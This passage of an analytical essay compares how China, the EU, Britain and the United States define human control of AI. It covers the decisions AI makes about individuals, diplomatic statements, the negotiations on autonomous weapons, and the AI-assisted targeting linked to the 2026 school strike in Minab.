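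The verb "take part" is as vague for software as it is for a committee member, who may cast the deciding vote or only supply a figure. Xi set no threshold for how much the algorithm must contribute or how serious the decision must be. The hypothetical employer's software takes part in all 1,000 decisions, and would arguably do so even if it only shortened CVs. A speech does not need the precision of a statute, and Chinese law on automated decisions is more exact.

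The Chinese noun 安全 covers both "safety", which usually means protection from accidents and errors, and "security", which usually means protection from attackers. The official translators used "security" in the question but "safety and security" where Xi described China's own policy. Someone who reads only the English question might think he was asking about hackers or national defence, but the Chinese could equally refer to errors, such as a loan model wrongly refusing people with two surnames.

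English-speaking governments can choose between "safety" and "security", and recently they have moved away from "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to emphasise threats such as weapons and cyberattacks. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months later.

Six days after the speech, the overseas edition of People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, put Xi's question to two experts. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, answered that AI fully makes the decision in only a few settings, and more often takes part in it or influences it. Xiao defined 安全 here as ensuring that AI does not weaken the reliability, fairness, controllability and accountability of decisions. By this definition, a system can be unsafe even if nobody has hacked it, leaked its data or fed it false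 information. Xiao would also examine the goals and priorities that developers write into an algorithm. For the invented employer, these would include the cut-off.

The other expert, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, pointed out that every computer program uses algorithms. This is a good reason for a threshold, because without one Xi's question covers all office software.

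Xiao came closer than Xi to setting a threshold, proposing that humans must exercise substantive judgment, and have enough time to do so, in decisions affecting lives, basic rights or major public interests. Xiao also proposed that the people affected should get explanations and a way to appeal. Xiao is an academic, and these proposals do not commit the government. Xiao conceded that neither China nor other countries have a mature and workable way to hold anyone accountable for algorithmic decisions.

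In the interview, Xiao called 人在环上, literally "people on the loop", a basic principle, which the newspaper explained in English as "Human-in-the-Loop". Engineers usually distinguish between the two. A person in the loop approves each decision, while a person on the loop watches the system and can step in. At a bank with 10,000 loan applications a day, the first would require 10,000 approvals, while the second might require only one employee watching a dashboard. The mismatch may only be a translation error, but "human control" can mean either arrangement, so the standard can easily slip from one to the other.

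### What governments mean by control

For a job applicant, human control may mean a right to have a person decide her case. For the organisation that runs the software, it means being able to override the system or switch it off. For a government, it may mean the state's own control over the technology, including which models companies may release, whose chips and data they depend on, and what the software may tell people.

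One kind of control does not guarantee the others. The hypothetical employer's IT manager can switch off the recruitment software in ten seconds, and the government can order the company to stop using it, but no one reads the 600 rejected applications. A small country could have an official decide every welfare claim personally and still depend on a foreign company's model, which the company could withdraw overnight. In Henan, local officials controlled the health codes completely and used them to stop a protest.

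China's statements often do not specify the kind of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of analysts' comments on the Shanghai conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllability" (可控) has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Arcesati was more interested in Xi's mention of "loss of control" (失控), his first known reference to that risk for AI in particular. She thinks it probably refers to AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, a failure of the operator's control, possibly on a very large scale. She is not sure that Chinese leaders share the concerns of AI safety researchers abroad, who often worry about superintelligent systems that could threaten human survival.

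Most of the measures Xi proposed would help an operator or a government keep control. The laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems he asked for would help the authorities notice and stop a dangerous system, but they would not give an applicant a hearing. He also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", presumably with American export controls in mind. That complaint is about states' control of technology.

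### China's statements from 2023 to 2026

Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China submitted it again to a UN commission two years later in *Contribution by China* (Government of China, 2025). The initiative gives equal weight to development and security. It asks organisations that develop AI to keep it under human control and to ensure that their systems can be reviewed, monitored and traced. This kind of control belongs to the operator, and the initiative does not give people affected by a decision the right to have a human make it.

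In July 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a longer text, the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. One point urges public bodies to be "leaders and pacesetters" in using AI for services such as healthcare and education, and to assess the systems' safety regularly. Hospitals and schools that use AI will soon be making decisions about people with it, but the plan has no rule on who decides and does not mention human review or appeals. It does call for less algorithmic bias and more transparency, which would make bad decisions easier to detect.

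The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) repeats that AI must always remain under human control and adds that AI agents "must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority", with limits on their behaviour and ways to trace it. This is the closest these international texts come to a rule about who decides. But it does not specify who defines the authority or whether any decisions must be kept from agents. An employer could meet the requirement by authorising its agent to reject every job applicant who scores below 60. China's domestic opinions on agents from May 2026 are stricter because they reserve some decisions for the user.

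In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University presents the statement's fifteen points as a new framework for global AI governance. That description is generous when applied to decisions about individuals. A chair's statement mainly shows what the host wanted to record, so the presence of delegates from more than 100 countries and organisations is not evidence that they all accepted each point.

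China released two further documents at the conference:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China and other organisations proposed an initiative to help AI agents from different companies and countries work together. As CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes it, the non-binding text is mostly about identification, technical interfaces and common standards, with safeguards for data and human dignity.
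- The industry ministry guided an action plan on AI ethics. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), companies should clarify the limits of their rights and responsibilities, and the ministry will promote technology that explains results and reduces bias.

An applicant could benefit indirectly from both, for instance by tracing which company's agent rejected her. Neither account mentions a right to a human decision.

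The Communist Party discusses the question more directly at home. Two days before Xi's speech, its theory journal *Qiushi* published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026), which criticised people who treat algorithms as the standard for making decisions. Wen sees a deeper danger in AI deciding how to distribute information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question how it works. A rejected applicant might make much the same complaint. Wen proposes laws, ethics reviews, company accountability and public education, but not a right for the applicant to demand human involvement.

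Arcesati, apparently referring to the same essay, takes it as a sign that the party may be leaning towards a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment. If so, China has not yet put that idea into its international texts in a form that anyone could apply.

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also founded an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Caixin Global (2026), the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and WAICO is independent of the UN system. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

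The agreement commits WAICO to a "people-centered principle" and to the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in the former Soviet region, lists wider access to AI technology among WAICO's objectives. The conference statement adds respect for each country's sovereignty. An organisation with these aims may well train officials and share software, but it is unlikely to criticise a member for letting an algorithm refuse people benefits.

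In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts of this kind, because many of these countries cannot afford the best American models and had no part in designing the existing institutions. She wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that WAICO is gaining support.

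### The EU, the G7 and Britain

Among the Western texts, the EU's come closest to a principle about individual decisions. In the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles of December 2022, the EU's institutions committed to human supervision of all algorithmic outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. The effect on the person thus serves as a threshold of sorts. But the declaration calls only for supervision, and it is not binding, unlike the GDPR and the AI Act.

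At the first session of the UN's dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the EU's representative mainly asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with skills and infrastructure first. Most other groups put safety first, and human oversight also scored highly. China's emphasis on development is therefore closer to what most governments asked for than its critics sometimes acknowledge.

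The G7 has mostly addressed the companies that build AI. Its Hiroshima process of 2023 produced a voluntary code of conduct on testing advanced systems, reducing their risks and reporting on them. The code supports developers' control of their systems but does little for the people on whom a bank or ministry later uses them. G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at their summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues found that child safety was prominent and that the other AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, even though the G7 had updated the process's reporting framework a month earlier.

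Britain's most specific statement is the government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025, written for its own civil service. Officials must have "meaningful human control at the right stages", and a person should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. The provision on validation is stricter than British data protection law, but the playbook is only internal guidance, like Canada's directive on automated decisions.

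Britain hosted the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where China, the United States and the EU all endorsed a declaration that listed "appropriate human oversight" among the issues to address. But in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, which China, India, France and most of the rest of the EU supported. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

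### The United States and international rules

The American position has changed the most. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States led a UN resolution that encouraged human oversight of automated decisions. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and his government refused to sign the Paris statement a few weeks later.

At the next summit, in India in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to The Korea Times (2026). He warned against subjecting AI to bureaucracies and "centralised control". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also spoke at the summit and said he wanted to make human control "a technical reality — not a slogan". Guterres was talking about people controlling machines, while Kratsios was worried about officials controlling companies, which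 is closer to the state's command of technology. The two views are compatible, but Kratsios's makes it harder to agree on who would check that a company's system was under control.

The Trump administration has rejected international rules but kept some domestic ones. The budget office's April 2025 memorandum still requires federal agencies to arrange suitable human oversight for high-impact systems and offer people a way to appeal.

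Tanner and colleagues summarise two US presidential documents from June 2026 on the government's relationship with AI companies. Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to some advanced models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Three days later, he signed a national security memorandum that directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company might impose such a limit to keep a person involved in certain decisions.

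#### Talks with China

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signalled that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" of AI with China (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). The two sides then held exchanges on AI alongside their trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi again urged that AI stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They nevertheless agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That choice suggests that they were thinking more of very powerful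 future systems than of software that sorts job applications.

In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the new dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report. Washington and Beijing were building direct channels to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents. Later that month in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

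Kratsios could support these talks without taking back anything he said in India, because an agreement that the two countries will telephone each other after an accident creates no international regulator and requires neither to change its laws. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts saw a shared risk but also continuing competition between them.

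### China's case for its approach

The Chinese government argues that a few rich countries should not write the rules for everyone, and that human control means little to countries that have no access to AI. Xi warned against "creating new historical injustice". He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with regional organisations, and an AI weather warning system for 30 countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) that Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand echoed his proposals, though this is the host's summary of what its guests said.

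The argument about access has some merit, because an official who does not understand an imported credit model cannot sensibly overrule it. Human review therefore depends on training. But the offer of 5,000 training places is small. If about 130 developing countries shared them equally, each could send about eight people a year.

China also presents its method as a balance. Xiao told People's Daily that too much regulation may suppress innovation, while too little creates new social risks, so a government should adjust its rules as the technology develops. Adjusting rules this way is sensible for technical standards, which can be out of date within a year, but it suits individual rights less well, because a person who wants to contest a refusal needs to know in advance what she is entitled to.

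Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality above its political preferences. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model with local data and traditional characters, however often it calls for respect for other cultures. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group is more hopeful. She observes that Chinese leaders used to mention AI safety briefly at the end of their remarks, while Xi gave it a prominent place. She connects this change with the progress of Chinese models, which are now good enough to make the risks seem less distant. But she also notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models, and that it is unclear whether action will follow.

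### Agreement and disagreement by principle

| Principle | China | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People should control AI | "Always under human control", with no threshold | Human supervision of outcomes that affect safety and fundamental rights | Meaningful human control when the government uses AI | Oversight of federal agencies' high-impact systems |
| A person affected can turn to a human | Partly, in domestic law; absent from its main international texts | Yes, in binding law | Yes, in domestic law | In some state laws and for some federal decisions |
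| Developers should make advanced models safe | Asks companies for prudence and guardrails | Binding duties | Mostly voluntary testing | Voluntary access before release |
| International bodies should set rules | Yes, with the UN at the centre, alongside WAICO | Yes, alongside its own laws | Depends on the text | No, but willing to talk to China directly |

All four accept that people should keep some control of AI, but they agree mostly on the ability to supervise or stop a system. Companies and governments want that ability for their own reasons, since no operator wants software it cannot switch off. A right to a human decision, by contrast, mainly benefits people other than the operator. The most important division here is between what governments put in their domestic laws and what they are prepared to promise abroad. China's data protection law, for example, gives people a right to refuse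 some automated decisions, but China has not made that right a theme of its diplomacy.

Of those in the table, only the EU has a general set of binding duties for developers of advanced models. The Shanghai conference statement asked "global leading AI enterprises" to develop their models prudently and equip them with guardrails. American officials might endorse the same aim but would object if an international body tried to enforce it.

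The sharpest disagreement is about who should make the rules. China wants the UN to have the central role, though it has placed its own new organisation outside the UN system. The United States rejects global governance but has built coalitions. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined the initiative at that summit, so working with the United States on chips has not required them to share its view of regulation.

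China and the United States can still endorse the same text. Both belong to APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, whose members issued the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) at a meeting in Chengdu a week after Xi's speech. The Chinese version encourages AI development that puts 安全 (safety or security) first and also welcomes market-oriented policies, so each government can quote language it favors. Some smaller countries do not want to choose a side. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks later.

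## Decisions to use force

Governments disagree about software for loans and job applications, but they mostly agree that people must decide whether to kill. UNESCO's recommendation, for instance, would generally keep life and death decisions away from AI. The laws on automated decisions offer little help here because the EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems and the Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence. The main rules come from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take precautions such as verifying what a target is. The law does not specify how much of that work a person must do.

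### The nuclear statement of 2024

When President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

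Each government published its own summary of the meeting, so the statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty. It gives neither side a way to inspect the other's systems.

The Lima statement's language on human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader bases that decision on warnings and advice, and software may produce both. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. If software had done Petrov's job and passed the alarm on, a person would still have decided whether to launch, but on the basis of a false report and with only minutes to question it. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review was broader and promised to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. The Lima statement adds only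 that the United States and China should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

In their Shenzhen agreement of November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people are to stay involved in major military decisions. A nuclear launch is certainly one of these, so the agreement came close to repeating the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. But an officer who passes on a computer's recommendation is "involved" without controlling the decision, and it is unclear whether the two leaders also reaffirmed the 2024 sentence.

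### What control means for an autonomous weapon

Negotiators have discussed human control in more detail under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and some other weapons. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on a draft text about lethal autonomous weapons.

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still qualifies if a person has set the parameters of the target. The draft bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For the rest, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by, among other things:

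- having a person assess the legal obligations;
- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission parameters by itself;
- making sure that it can be deactivated in time or will deactivate or destroy itself.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for four hours and attack up to three missile launchers, without anyone approving each attack. The draft would allow this if the commander can predict well enough what the drone will hit. The commander therefore exercises control mostly before the launch, and one person's judgement covers several attacks. The manager who chose the cut-off in the recruitment example exercised control in roughly the same way, but the British data protection regulator would not accept that as meaningful involvement.

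A looser test makes military sense because a system that shoots down incoming missiles cannot wait for someone to approve each shot. But setting limits in advance works only if the weapon behaves predictably, and the negotiators' drafts have differed on whether to require this. An earlier draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the December text had dropped this requirement and did not clearly ban weapons that lack human control. The July 2026 draft again included a similar requirement, according to a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026).

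On the last day of UN talks on AI weapons, American and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed from the text, along with a reference to ethics and a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, attributes this account to the Washington Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Tan writes for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an obvious interest in the story. But Austria also complained publicly that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

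The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. It still requires "control and human judgement", but countries interpret the phrase differently. Italy said people could exercise control directly or indirectly. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. If Türkiye is right, the phrase mostly restates what the law of armed conflict already requires.

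### National positions and China's definition

The main powers set out their positions a week later, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's November review conference. Their positions differed widely, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States praised the agreed text and asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies. Four European states agreed more on the need for human control than on how soon to make it law. Austria wanted negotiations on a binding protocol to begin at once. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. France could accept a mandate to negotiate but was willing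 to settle for less. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support but did not call for a treaty.

China was brief. It supported the "continuous development of rules" and a new mandate that everyone could accept. This sounds closer to Austria than to Russia, but a ban that China supports might cover very little. In a 2022 working paper for the same talks, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and gave the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics:

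1. They are lethal.
2. They operate without human intervention or control throughout the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim regardless of the conditions and the target.
5. They learn by themselves and may develop beyond what people expected.

China appears to consider a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. The drone that hunts missile launchers is autonomous under the December draft, but it is not unacceptable by China's definition if its operator can recall it, it attacks only launchers, and it does not learn during the mission. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because the army could not stop it from attacking its own troops. A ban limited to such weapons would therefore require China to give up almost nothing. In 2018 China also made clear that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous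 weapons, but not on developing them.

The bans in the experts' draft are also narrow, and mostly cover weapons that nobody could lawfully use anyway. But under the draft, unlike under China's approach, one serious defect is enough for a ban. If commanders cannot anticipate and limit what a weapon will hit, the draft forbids its use, even if the weapon has an off switch.

### The 2026 review conference

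A clear majority at the November conference in Geneva initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The proposal then shrank, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft contained only a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

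Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia, but Løvold reports that the refusals on the last night came from Russia, and that the United States had helped weaken the text over the preceding days.

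Under the CCW's consensus rule, any party can block the next step. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter but might not bind the armies that matter most, which is presumably why South Africa and South Korea warned against moving the talks. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which the International Committee of the Red Cross published on its law blog on 3 December, calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

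### Software that proposes targets

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that only proposes targets. If an officer approves each strike, a person has intervened, so the software falls outside the experts' December definition.

The US military uses such a system, Maven, from the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images with other intelligence to help staff find and choose targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours at the start of the war with Iran.

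A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each. If a proper check took two hours, those teams could have approved only 240 targets a day, and the military would have needed 84 teams to approve 1,000. The teams may have had more time than this, because planners often prepare targets long before a war. But a target prepared early may be out of date by the time of a strike, because a building's use can change after it is listed.

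Like the recruiter with 400 ranked applicants, officers in this position are allowed to reject a recommendation but lack the time or information to find a reason to do so. Automation bias makes this harder. Requiring a person to approve every strike does not address these problems. It would help more to limit recommended targets to the number staff can check, and to show officers how old each piece of evidence is.

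According to Tan, a 2023 Pentagon directive contains provisions similar to those the diplomats deleted in Geneva. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the attack was an American air strike and a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

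*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials named overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, together with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. The article's headline names only AI, which goes further than this evidence. *Bloomberg* (Vedomosti, 2026), a Russian newspaper's summary, also lists AI as one of several causes.

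Bloomberg reported in June that an American analyst noticed in 2019 that a supposed naval facility in Minab was a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool not connected to the official target database, so the correction never reached the commanders. This account comes from *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a forum repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, so its details may be unreliable.

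If the account is correct, an officer who checked the target against the official database would also have seen it listed as a naval facility. South Africa's grant appeals had the same weakness, because reviewing an incorrect record again leads to the same error. Planners working entirely by hand might also have chosen the school, but a slower process might have given somebody time to order a new satellite image or ask the analysts who knew the area.

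Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, which could confirm or refute this. Nobody has publicly established who approved the strike, what that person saw, or how long they had to decide. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person could still have relied too heavily on Maven. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. In June, Trump said he had seen nothing to suggest that the missile was American.

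Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if Maven did recommend the school, because software that accurately displays a wrong database entry has not malfunctioned. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether Maven should have been designed to warn users that the entry was years old. Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

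US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could prevent a similar error if the software compares old database entries with recent images, which might show a playground, but it will repeat the error if it only checks the same database again.
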